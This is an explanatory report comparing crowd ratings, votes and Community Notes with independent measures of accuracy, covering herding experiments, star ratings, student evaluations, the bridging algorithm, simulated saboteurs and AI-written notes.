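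### Party, knowledge and errors

In Allen and colleagues' experiment, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more than those who preferred the Republicans did, even about non-political articles. In both groups, people agreed with the fact-checkers more if they knew more about politics or did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to check an answer that comes to mind quickly.

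Excluding the weaker half of raters did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, because the weaker raters' errors were varied enough to cancel out. But choosing better raters roughly halved the number needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement with each other.

Resnick and colleagues found a larger political difference. Seven liberals who had searched for evidence were enough to match three journalists, while 18 conservatives who had done the same could not match two. The liberal raters may have been better informed, or the journalists may have shared their political bias, which would make agreement with journalists a poor measure of accuracy. The researchers say that their data cannot separate these explanations. The possibility of shared bias also matters for trust in fact-checkers, since 70% of Republicans think they are biased, according to a survey that Allen and colleagues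 cite.

A politically balanced crowd is easier to defend against that charge, and its members' partisan errors cancel to the extent that they are equal and opposite. In Allen and colleagues' data, a mixed crowd did not agree with the fact-checkers significantly less than a crowd of only Democrats. But balance cannot correct a mistake that both sides make. Allen and colleagues also note that the two American parties are roughly equal in size. Where one group is much larger, a simple average could let that group get falsehoods about a minority rated as true.

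Roitero and colleagues examined what predicts a person's errors. About 600 American workers judged statements by US and Australian politicians, using a search engine from which the researchers had removed the experts' verdicts. Liberals separated true statements from false ones better than conservatives did, and opponents of a wall on the US border with Mexico did better than supporters. Neither the party people said they identified with nor their views on climate regulation made a significant difference. The differences were modest and the researchers made many comparisons, so any single result is weak evidence. However, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) cites another crowdsourcing experiment, by La Barbera and colleagues, that found a strong effect of raters' political background.

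In Roitero and colleagues' study, more reflective workers and older workers tended to be slightly more accurate, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.13. Education and income had no significant effect, so a website would have gained little by admitting only graduates as raters. Workers had the most consistent difficulty judging how false a statement was. Their pooled ratings separated broadly true statements from broadly false ones, but did not reliably distinguish neighbouring grades such as "false" and "pants on fire".

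### Visible party labels

People may also judge differently when they know which side their fellow raters are on. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*. Each of 432 participants wrote an explanatory note for a political post alone, then revised it with a partner in an online chat. Some pairs had nicknames that showed their party, such as "Democrat 1", and others had neutral ones. Three experts from outside the US then rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10.

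Working together improved the notes by 0.76 points when the partners' party was hidden, but by only 0.16 when it was visible. Separate panels of Democrats and Republicans also rated the notes, and neither panel's ratings showed an improvement when the writers had seen each other's party. Party labels reduced the benefit even for partners from the same party, so hostility between opponents cannot be the whole explanation. Pairs who saw the labels also added less text to their notes, but this does not fully explain the difference.

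Everyone wrote alone first, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second attempt. That doesn't explain the effect of the labels, since both groups had a second attempt. Mixed pairs improved their notes more than Republican pairs did on posts by Republicans (0.78 points against 0.11), but the make-up of a pair made no significant difference on posts by Democrats. Hiding the labels was therefore more dependable than mixing the pairs politically. The experiment measured how helpful the notes were, so it didn't test whether labels also distort judgments of truth.

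### Judging truth on request

In the experiments on news, the researchers chose what people rated. Allen and colleagues assigned articles at random, so supporters of one party could not gather to mark down an article they disliked. They warn that their results may not hold in systems where users choose what to rate, because organised groups could target particular items.

The researchers also asked directly whether an article was accurate or misleading. People can evidently answer that question well enough for a few dozen answers to be informative, but they can click a like button without considering it. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier research in which social media users often upvoted and shared articles without thinking about them carefully, or even reading them. When experimenters prompted people to think about accuracy, the articles they were willing to share were more often accurate.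 They already had some ability to tell true from false, but had not fully used it when deciding what to share.

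## Votes, likes and star ratings compared with independent measures of quality

Most websites don't ask visitors whether a post is true, and they usually show how other people have voted. The paid raters in the news experiments generally couldn't see each other's answers, so their judgments were closer to independent.

### Herding after a single vote

A comment with many upvotes may be good, or it may have been lucky with its first few voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's 2013 paper *Social influence bias* separated the two explanations by adding votes to randomly chosen comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the experiment covered 101,281 new comments on a social news site over five months. The researchers gave 4,049 of them an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left the rest alone. Because the choice was random, the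 three groups should have been about equally good on average, so any large difference in their later scores must have come from the added vote.

The upvote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive in relative terms, and the upvoted comments ended with scores 25% higher on average than the untouched ones.

Early downvotes had no net effect on final scores. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users corrected the downvote while others copied it, and the two reactions cancelled out. On this site, then, only an undeserved advantage tended to grow.

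The added votes could have changed people's opinions or changed who voted. Taylor reports that they prompted more voting, but that there was little evidence they attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes also changed within subgroups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Herding was strongest for comments on politics, business, and culture and society.

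In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran similar experiments on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums called subreddits. A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Every two minutes for five months, their software picked a new post and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, and a second program did the same for comments. They recorded each post's or comment's score four days later, leaving out their own votes.

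Across 93,019 posts, one random upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one random downvote lowered it by 5%. Posts given the random upvote were also about 25% more likely than untouched posts to reach a score of 2,000. These averages depend heavily on a few high-scoring posts, since at least half of all posts ended with a score of 2 or less. For comments, an upvote did not significantly change the average score, but a downvote reduced it by 37%.

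Reddit users therefore didn't offset downvotes on comments as users of the first site had. This may be because the sites display comments differently. The first site sorted them by time, so a downvoted comment kept its place. Reddit sorts them by votes and by default shows only the top 200 in a thread, so an early downvote can push a comment out of view. Glenski and Weninger also think greater visibility explains most of the gain for upvoted posts. If so, a random vote can change a Reddit score without changing anyone's opinion of the post. The score still partly reflects luck, or early votes from a few friends.

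### Choosing images without seeing the votes

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to test how much these scores still reveal about people's preferences. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles but not their scores. They chose the image they preferred and also guessed which had done better on Reddit, a question that served mainly to make the game fun. The game selected the pairs, so players could not seek out images they already liked. In early 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 choices across 400 pairs of images, about 50 per pair.

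The ground truth was whichever image most players preferred, so the game tested whether votes show what people like when they can't see each other's votes. That is a more modest question than whether votes track truth. The image with the higher Reddit score was the majority's choice in 68% of pairs, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. View counts on Imgur, which hosted many of the images, matched the majority's choice about as often, at 65%.

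Large differences in score predicted the majority's preference much better than small ones. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the majority preferred the higher-scoring image in almost 90% of pairs, though there were few such pairs. Among images in the top quarter, differences in score meant little. The overall figure of 68% therefore depends on which pairs the researchers used. They left out pairs of low-scoring images, which test players had found too hard, and most of the remaining pairs were fairly close in rank.

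Some of the mismatches came from errors in the ground truth, because players seldom agreed strongly. If 52% of all potential players prefer one image, a majority of 50 randomly chosen players will favour it only about 61% of the time. Even a perfect Reddit score would then appear wrong on almost four in ten such pairs. Consistent with this, Reddit scores matched the majority in about 60% of pairs where players disagreed most and about 75% where they agreed most. But chance in a panel of 50 cannot easily explain many of the mismatches that remained where players agreed most.

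The players' tastes may also have differed from those of the original voters. Many players came from a Reddit forum about games, and they saw the images months or years after publication. But heavy Reddit users were no better than non-users at guessing which image had scored higher. Scores from smaller subreddits matched players' preferences better, perhaps because posts there face less competition for attention, but a comparison of eight subreddits can't establish that.

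Glenski and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who ran eight copies of an online music market that ranked songs by previous downloads. Songs that people liked most when choosing independently rarely fell to the bottom, and the least-liked rarely stayed at the top, but the order in between was unpredictable. In a study of YouTube, by contrast, even a huge gap in views did not reliably mean that most people preferred the same video. One possible reason is that people agree less about which topics they want to watch than about which photographs are good.

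### Votes on answers in a simulated course

An explanation of programming or art can be judged by testing what people learn from it. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (Celis, Krafft and Kobe, 2016) used such tests to compare visible and hidden votes. The researchers paid 1,211 people to take part in two simulated online courses. In each course, ten people answered questions and explained their answers, in a format modelled on question-and-answer sites. Panels of 25 others upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three panels could see the running totals, with the most popular explanations at the top. A fourth saw the explanations in random order with no totals. For each panel, about 100 new learners then read its top two explanations for each lesson and took a test.

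Professors who had no part in the experiment graded every explanation. According to their grades, visible and hidden votes selected explanations of about the same quality. Both tended to do better than random selection but worse than the researchers' own expert choices.

The ranking was different when based on learners' reports. Those who read explanations chosen by visible votes reported more improvement than those who read explanations chosen by hidden votes or by the experts, but the advantage over the expert group was no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The visible-vote group also had the highest average test score, though it was not significantly higher than the hidden-vote group's.

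Reported learning is partly an impression. Learners' ratings of their own skill after the course correlated at only 0.31 with their test scores, so the visible votes may have favoured explanations that felt clear over those that taught the most. But the visible votes may also have produced better pairs of explanations, which the professors' grades could have missed because professors graded explanations one at a time, while learners read two together. Each course also had only one hidden-vote panel, so an unusual panel could explain some of the difference.

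The experiment gives a reason to doubt that herding always makes votes less useful. When there are few voters, showing a running total may draw attention to a good explanation that people would otherwise miss. Votes in the art course were more concentrated when people could see the totals. In the programming course, where professors gave the average explanation only 2.4 out of 10, voters picked similar winners whether or not they could see the totals, probably because there were few good explanations to choose from.

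### Stars and laboratory tests

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared product ratings with laboratory test scores from Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation. It covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. Of two products, the one with the higher average Amazon rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, according to the researchers' university (CU Boulder, 2016). If ratings and test scores both followed bell curves, this would mean a correlation of about 0.22.

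Average ratings also did not predict the resale prices of used products. Among products with the same test scores, ratings were higher for premium brands and more expensive products, so buyers may partly have been rating a brand's image. Shoppers still gave the average rating more weight than the price or the number of ratings, and they relied on it no less when it came from too few people to be reliable.

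Köcher and Köcher also found in *Should We Reach for the Stars?* that star ratings matched test scores poorly, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one set of products. But Winer and Fader (2016) argue in *Objective vs. Online Ratings* that a low correlation is unsurprising for statistical reasons.

Random noise alone can weaken a correlation considerably. As an invented example, suppose that if every buyer left a rating, the averages for different products would have a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, while individual ratings of one product have a standard deviation of 1.2. The average of ten ratings would then have a typical random error of 0.38 stars, larger than the 0.3-star standard deviation between products. A correlation of 0.5 between all buyers' opinions and the test scores would shrink to about 0.31. De Langhe and colleagues found that many averages were based on too few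 ratings. Such noise would mean that buyers are better judges than the correlation suggests, but it wouldn't make the stars more useful to a shopper, who sees only the noisy average.

Star ratings might also reflect things that owners notice and laboratory tests miss, such as a kettle that stops working after a year. The resale prices are some evidence against this, because second-hand buyers should pay more for products that last. They are weaker evidence about qualities that matter only to the first owner, such as easy installation.

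### Student ratings and examination results

Universities use student ratings to help decide which teachers to hire and promote. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, examined whether students learn more from highly rated teachers. They combined 97 studies of courses in which different teachers taught separate groups of students who all took the same exam. Each study measured the correlation between a group's average rating of its teacher and its average exam score.

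An influential 1981 analysis by Cohen put the correlation between students' ratings of their teachers and how much they learned at 0.43. Uttl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 before correcting for a bias towards small studies. Most of the studies covered only a few sections of a course, and the smallest tended to report the highest correlations, some above 0.9. With five sections, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.20 for 100 sections. If significant results are more likely to be published, the small studies that appear in journals will often be those that found a very high correlation by chance.

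Correcting for this bias reduced the estimate to between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the method. Among the 34 studies that also accounted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08.

The main weakness of this evidence is that few of the studies assigned students to teachers at random. Able students may choose highly rated teachers, which would make ratings look more informative than they are. But if struggling students choose those teachers, their exam results could hide how much the teachers helped them. Statistical controls for ability remove these effects only if they capture the relevant differences between students. A final exam also measures only part of what a course teaches.

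Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) had reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined nine meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium overall effect. But combining meta-analyses doesn't remove their biases, and Uttl and colleagues found that none of the seven earlier ones they reviewed had properly considered the effect of small studies. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) compared course ratings at a veterinary school with results from an external exam in the same subjects, and also concluded that ratings don't reflect learning. Because they compared different courses, the appeal of each subject may also have affected the ratings.

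Uttl and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 340 students in which fewer than ten were "very interested" in taking any statistics course, while nearly half were very interested in abnormal psychology. Equally good teachers of the two subjects would probably receive different ratings.

### What raters can judge for themselves

One common scale for comparing the results is how often the higher-rated of two items was also better by the independent standard. For teachers, the figure below assumes that the two measures have a correlation of 0.10 and that both follow bell curves.

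| Ratings | Independent standard | Higher-rated item was better | Could raters judge this themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes on images | Preferences of players who saw no votes | 68% | Yes |
| Amazon star ratings | Laboratory test scores | 57% | Only in part |
| Student ratings of teachers | Exam results | About 53% | Hardly |

Crowd approval matches independent measures of quality most closely where raters could judge quality for themselves. People know which of two photographs they prefer. The owner of a smoke alarm knows whether it was easy to install, but may never learn whether it would go off in time. Students know whether they enjoyed a lecture, but not how much they would have learned from someone else. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their raters, their standards and the pairs they compared. The photographs had the easiest test, because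 it compared one measure of liking with another.

Readers of a health or news post often can't check its claims. The number of likes also depends on how many people saw the post. If 10,000 people see a true post and 5% like it, it gets 500 likes. If 100,000 see a false post and 1% like it, it gets 1,000, even though people who saw the true post were five times as likely to like it. Glenski and Weninger remark that top-scoring comments frequently contain incorrect facts, but they did not measure how often.

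When ratings and quality don't match, researchers can seldom tell why from a website's records alone. Raters may have judged quality badly, or they may have judged something else, such as price or friendliness. Glenski and colleagues point out that people with strong feelings about an item are more likely to rate it, so the raters may not be typical of everyone who used it. Early votes may also have determined who saw the item. A good match can be misleading too. If a favourable expert review persuades buyers to leave five stars, their ratings will agree with the expert's even if the buyers noticed nothing about the product's quality themselves.

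Experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Muchnik and colleagues isolated the influence of earlier votes by adding votes at random, and players in the image game couldn't choose what to rate. The comparison of Amazon ratings with test scores, however, used products that buyers had chosen for themselves. The ratings were a poor guide to test performance, but we can't tell from this comparison how well the same buyers would have judged products assigned to them at random.

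## Community Notes: agreement across political sides as a test of accuracy

An ordinary vote count weights every vote equally, so a post can reach the top of a page with support from only one political side. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short Community Notes explaining what is wrong with misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only when people who usually disagree with each other have rated it favourably, an approach researchers call bridging.

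Community Notes began in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch. X started showing notes directly under posts in November 2022 and then extended the programme worldwide, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the think tank R Street. Facebook and TikTok have since adopted the same core algorithm (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

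### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X doesn't ask its raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fitting the formula

predicted rating = baseline + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint).

The baseline is the same for every rating, and leniency is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint can each be positive or negative, so their product raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. Note helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain. A program adjusts all these values at once to find the best fit between the predictions and the known ratings. As a result, people who rate the same notes similarly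 get similar viewpoints.

The viewpoints are largely political. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament those accounts followed. An account's position on its country's main political divide predicted which side the notes on its posts fell on, with an average AUC of 0.81.

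Truong and colleagues describe a basic rule under which X shows a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. The live system adds further checks. To illustrate the basic rule, suppose there are 80 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1, all equally lenient. One note gets approval from 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 74 of the 100 raters. Another gets approval from 70% of each side, or 70 raters. The first note ranks higher on a simple average.

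For the bridging calculation, let the baseline be 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues obtained by running the algorithm on X's real data. To match the first note's average ratings of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the formula needs a helpfulness of 0.33 and a viewpoint of −0.4:

- left: 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.4 = 0.9
- right: 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.4 = 0.1

The second note gets a helpfulness of 0.53 and a viewpoint of 0. Only the second note passes.

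The 80 to 20 split doesn't affect this calculation. Bridging in effect gives the two sides equal weight, however many raters each has. But it doesn't require a majority on both sides. In this simplified version, a note with 90% approval on the left would pass with just over 24% approval on the right.

Suppose only left-leaning raters see a note, and all of them rate it helpful. The note could be very helpful or merely match their viewpoint, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well. The formula penalizes large values five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. The note gets a helpfulness of about 0.14 and a viewpoint of −0.69 and fails both tests, and having five hundred such raters instead of five would not help it.

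The formula doesn't refer to truth or to notes, so developers could also apply it to ratings of AI answers. It removes approval that depends on a rater's side. Anything that appeals to both sides stays in the helpfulness term, including accuracy, a polite tone and shared misconceptions.

X also judges raters by how often they agree with the collective outcome. Truong and colleagues explain that the algorithm excludes raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two-thirds of the time. Before they can write notes, users must rate several notes in line with the status those notes eventually receive. These rules keep out careless raters and saboteurs, but they also penalise anyone who is right when the consensus is wrong.

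### How strongly politics predicts ratings

Allen, Martel and Rand studied the Birdwatch pilot in their 2022 paper *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's summary, raters' partisanship strongly predicted their ratings, and users were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically.

*Two Fault Lines* estimated how much viewpoint affects ratings by fitting X's formula to 55.7 million ratings from a July 2026 release and testing it on ratings held back from the fit. With only the baseline, leniency and helpfulness terms, the typical error was 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a viewpoint for each rater and note reduced it to 0.309, which cut the squared error by about a third. Viewpoint therefore matters a great deal, but raters don't simply vote along party lines.

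Note writers take sides too. In a larger set of ratings from June 2026, 71% of notes fell on their author's side of the main divide, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The most active 10% of raters had cast 61.5% of the ratings, so a fairly small group shapes the result.

Partisan motives can still produce accurate corrections. Rand argues in an article from MIT Sloan that if people mostly flag false posts by their opponents, the two sides will police each other. He and his colleagues asked professional fact-checkers to assess 57 posts that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed with the users on 86% of the posts. This standard is lenient because fact-checkers often disagree and one vote was enough. The check also covered only flagged posts, so it can't show how many misleading posts users did not flag.

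### The accuracy of published notes

Ayers and colleagues directly tested the accuracy of Community Notes in *Characteristics of X's (Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. They randomly sampled 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

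They judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5%, or one note, inaccurate. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) adds that 49% of the notes cited highly credible sources, 44% moderately credible ones and 7% low-credibility ones. Allowing for chance in a sample of 205, the true share of entirely accurate notes was probably between 94% and 99%.

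Volunteers can quickly find good evidence about vaccines, so the result may not carry over to a disputed story from a war zone. But raters seem to reward good sourcing more generally. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed 21.3% of US notes that cited professional fact-checks, compared with about 12% of all notes worldwide. The figure was 26.9% for right-leaning writers and 17.6% for left-leaning ones. Perhaps a right-leaning writer who cites a fact-checker appeals to both sides. *Two Fault Lines* cites research by Solovev and Pröllochs in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds of a favourable rating, while links to strongly biased sources reduced them.

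Truong and colleagues, who are critical of the system, acknowledge that earlier studies found published notes generally accurate. Readers can use the JAMA figure to judge how far to trust a note that appears, but not to draw conclusions when no note appears, because the sample can't be used to estimate how many accurate notes X never showed. In the June 2026 data behind *Two Fault Lines*, X had shown only 9.0% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines.

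### Scams and politics

Most notes never reach the public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed every note up to March 2025 and found that X had shown 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading, while raters had rejected 2.8%. The other 85.2% were unresolved, either because too few people had rated them or because the ratings didn't show enough agreement between sides.

The proportion of notes shown depends heavily on the subject. The table compares US notes from that study with notes from all countries in the later data. The two studies used different keyword lists to identify subjects, so the rows match only roughly.

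| Subject of the note | Shown, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Shown, *Two Fault Lines* |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| US candidates and parties (first study) or elections (second) | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Israel and the Palestinians | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Immigration | not measured | 6.7% |
| All notes, worldwide | 12.0% | 10.9% |

Around the 2024 US presidential election, X showed 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all US notes from the same weeks. It also showed a smaller share of election notes around the 2024 British election (8.2% against 10.9%), the 2024 French election (12.8% against 16.8%) and the 2025 German election (8.6% against 11.9%), though the gaps were smaller than in the US.

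Differences between accounts are even larger. Published notes appeared on 2.6% of Elon Musk's annotated posts and 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign, but on about a third of those by one prominent conspiracy account. But these figures cover only posts that were still online. People had deleted 33% of posts with a published note and 15% of other annotated posts, so an account that quickly deleted its corrected posts would seem to have escaped correction. The figures by subject avoid this problem because they come from the text of the notes, which X keeps.

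A low display rate for political notes doesn't prove that X is withholding accurate corrections. Some of their writers may be arguing with an opinion or correcting something trivial, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check the accuracy of the unresolved notes. Other notes may have too few raters. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X showed 7.8% of notes in Greek script, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the researchers put the Greek rate at 11.7%, slightly above the global figure.

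Truong and colleagues cite a study of misleading posts that had accurate notes. X never showed the notes on 74% of those posts.

### The missing votes in Los Angeles

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026 was a hard test for bridging. Posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traces the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated feed. The feed updated the totals for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, and added the votes for Pratt's group sixty seconds later. Someone took a screenshot during those sixty seconds. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than Bass (12,850) or the third main candidate, Nithya Raman (9,521).

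Anyone could check the claim against the county's public records. The US Attorney in Los Angeles, an official in the Trump administration's Justice Department, reviewed them and called the claim false. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that had spread the rumour and drawn about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rebutted the rumour, but X showed none of them. A tool that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from notes with no consensus put nearly all of them in the second group.

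Bridging also kept X from showing eight false notes that defended the rumour, one of which put the odds of such a shutout at one in trillions. DiResta's explanation is that a faction with a strong reason to believe a claim can veto its correction. We can't tell from the ratings why people withheld approval. Nor can we tell how often the system fails from one rumour, which DiResta chose because the system failed. But the evidence was clear and the notes had plenty of ratings, which rules out two innocent explanations.

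An invented example shows how this failure can coexist with the 97% accuracy in the JAMA study. Suppose a correct note that embarrasses the right persuades the left 90% of the time and the right 10% of the time, while an incorrect one persuades the left 50% of the time and the right 2% of the time. If the two sides judge independently, both approve 9% of the correct notes and 1% of the incorrect ones. If half of the proposed notes are correct, then 90% of the notes that appear are correct, but so are 48% of those that don't. The absence of a note is therefore almost no evidence that a post is accurate, even though a note that does appear is good evidence against it.

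### A second axis of disagreement

X's formula gives every rater and note a single viewpoint value, but people in the same party can still disagree about whether to trust a health agency or a national newspaper. *Two Fault Lines* tests whether one value is enough by refitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, with two viewpoint values for each rater and note.

The first axis separated left from right. Notes about Ukraine and COVID-19 lay furthest from the centre on the second axis, while notes about immigration, the most politically divisive subject, lay near the centre. The researchers interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, though they did not measure trust directly. Part of the axis may reflect region or language instead.

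The second axis could have been a by-product of the fitting, because an extra axis always absorbs some variation, even in random noise. The researchers therefore estimated raters' positions without any COVID-19 or Ukraine notes, then used those positions to predict the same people's ratings of those notes. Adding the second axis reduced the typical error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID-19 and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. Shuffling the second-axis positions among raters removed the improvement. This is good evidence that people carry a second viewpoint from one subject to another, but it doesn't show that the viewpoint is trust in institutions, because the second axis in this test only weakly matched the one in the main analysis.

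The researchers then took the 20% of notes that divided raters least by politics, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had shown 71.5% of the notes nearest the centre and 11.7% of those furthest from it. So a note can unite left and right and still have little chance of appearing if it divides people along the second axis.

The two-axis version also gave these notes low helpfulness scores, so this drop can't simply be blamed on X's one-axis formula. X would not show the notes under its current rule even if it adopted the second axis, and some may really be less helpful. But the one-axis formula records them as mildly unpopular with everyone, which loses the information that people at one end of the second axis like them. Whether X should use that information is a separate choice. X would publish fewer notes than now if it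 required agreement across both divides, and more if it accepted agreement across either one.

### Simulated raters, honest and dishonest

Nobody knows each note's true helpfulness, so researchers can't use X's records to measure how often the algorithm misclassifies notes. Truong and colleagues instead simulated notes and raters with known properties and ran the ratings through X's published code. Most of their simulated datasets had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with an average of about 92 ratings per note, distributed as unevenly as in the real data. They chose settings that reproduced the real mix of favourable and unfavourable ratings.

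In a preliminary test where each of 2,000 raters judged all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left out only 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication. With realistic numbers of ratings, it left out 30–40% of them under the mildest conditions and more than 40% under most others. It left out over 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published did not deserve publication.

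The simulations also included raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. If about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, no deserving note was published. X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working at about the same point, because there were enough saboteurs to shift the consensus it used to identify them. Once about 20% of raters marked down only one side's helpful notes, they could suppress all of that side's helpful notes without affecting the other side's. In polarised crowds whose members mostly rated their own side's notes, or mostly the other side's, fewer saboteurs were needed, in some cases about 5% of the crowd.

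These percentages come from a simulated crowd, and nobody knows how many real raters behave like the saboteurs. Other simulation settings would also have reproduced the real mix of ratings. The simulated raters had only one kind of political bias and followed a decision rule the researchers chose.

The simulation also counted a note as helpful only if its true helpfulness value was above the threshold, so publishing a note just below it counted as an error. Many of the errors were this small. Without saboteurs or polarisation, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. "Unhelpful" in the simulation doesn't mean false, so the results don't contradict the JAMA study. They support the narrower point that an algorithm of this kind can leave out many good notes even when every rater is honest.

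### AI-written notes

X has let approved AI programs write notes since 2025, and human volunteers still rate them. Li and Bakker built one of these programs and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). The program searched the web and X for evidence, drafted a note and filtered out weak drafts. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

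Raters preferred the AI notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X nevertheless showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. An AI program could write about a post only after enough users had asked for a note, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). The penalty in X's formula holds down the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

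Li and Bakker measured how helpful raters found the notes, but did not check the notes' accuracy against an independent ground truth. Raters described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. Those qualities often accompany accuracy, but a fluent program can write a neutral, well-sourced note that is wrong. In the Los Angeles case, X's own AI drafting tool cited NBC News and Wikipedia in a note that wrongly confirmed that Pratt had received no votes in one batch. The tool had checked that the screenshot was genuine but not whether the claim was true. It later corrected the note, which raters had not approved. The AI notes' higher ratings could still reflect greater accuracy, and expert checks of both sets of notes would settle the question.

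R Street analysed seven months of notes by 24 AI accounts and found that X had shown 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. For political notes, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. The choice of posts probably explains part of this gap. In Li and Bakker's study, all the human notes were on posts that users had asked to have checked, and X showed 18.0% of those notes too, twice the average for human notes in R Street's data. Posts that many users flag may be easier to correct in a way that both sides accept.

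R Street also calculated a success rate among notes that received a final verdict: 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. This rate excludes notes that never got enough ratings, which is reasonable when comparing writers. But it also excludes notes that the algorithm blocked because their support was one-sided, including the disputed political corrections whose accuracy is hardest to judge from ratings.

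### Withholding disputed notes to protect trust

The case for leaving disputed notes unpublished is that a correction only works on people willing to believe it. If X showed every note that one party considered accurate, the other party might come to see all notes as partisan, including the ones about scams and fake videos that nearly everyone accepts. An operator who cannot tell which side is right may also prefer a rule that neither side can control by outnumbering the other.

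Notes appear to be widely trusted across the political spectrum, according to de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025). In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, they analysed a year of X's data for ISD, a research organisation, and advised the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. They think people trust notes because volunteers write them, the process is open and the notes contain explanations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite research in which users trusted notes more than warnings from expert fact-checkers. Published notes also reduce resharing of the posts they correct, according to work cited in *Two Fault Lines*.

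But comparing notes with experts' warnings can't show how much of this trust depends on withholding disputed notes, because the two also differ in who writes them and how much they explain. To find out, X would have to vary the threshold and measure whether trust fell as more disputed notes appeared.

Withholding a note can also mislead readers, who may take its absence as a sign that the post is accurate. *Two Fault Lines* cites an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which attaching warnings to some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. If Community Notes has the same effect, reliably correcting scams could make an uncorrected election rumour more believable.

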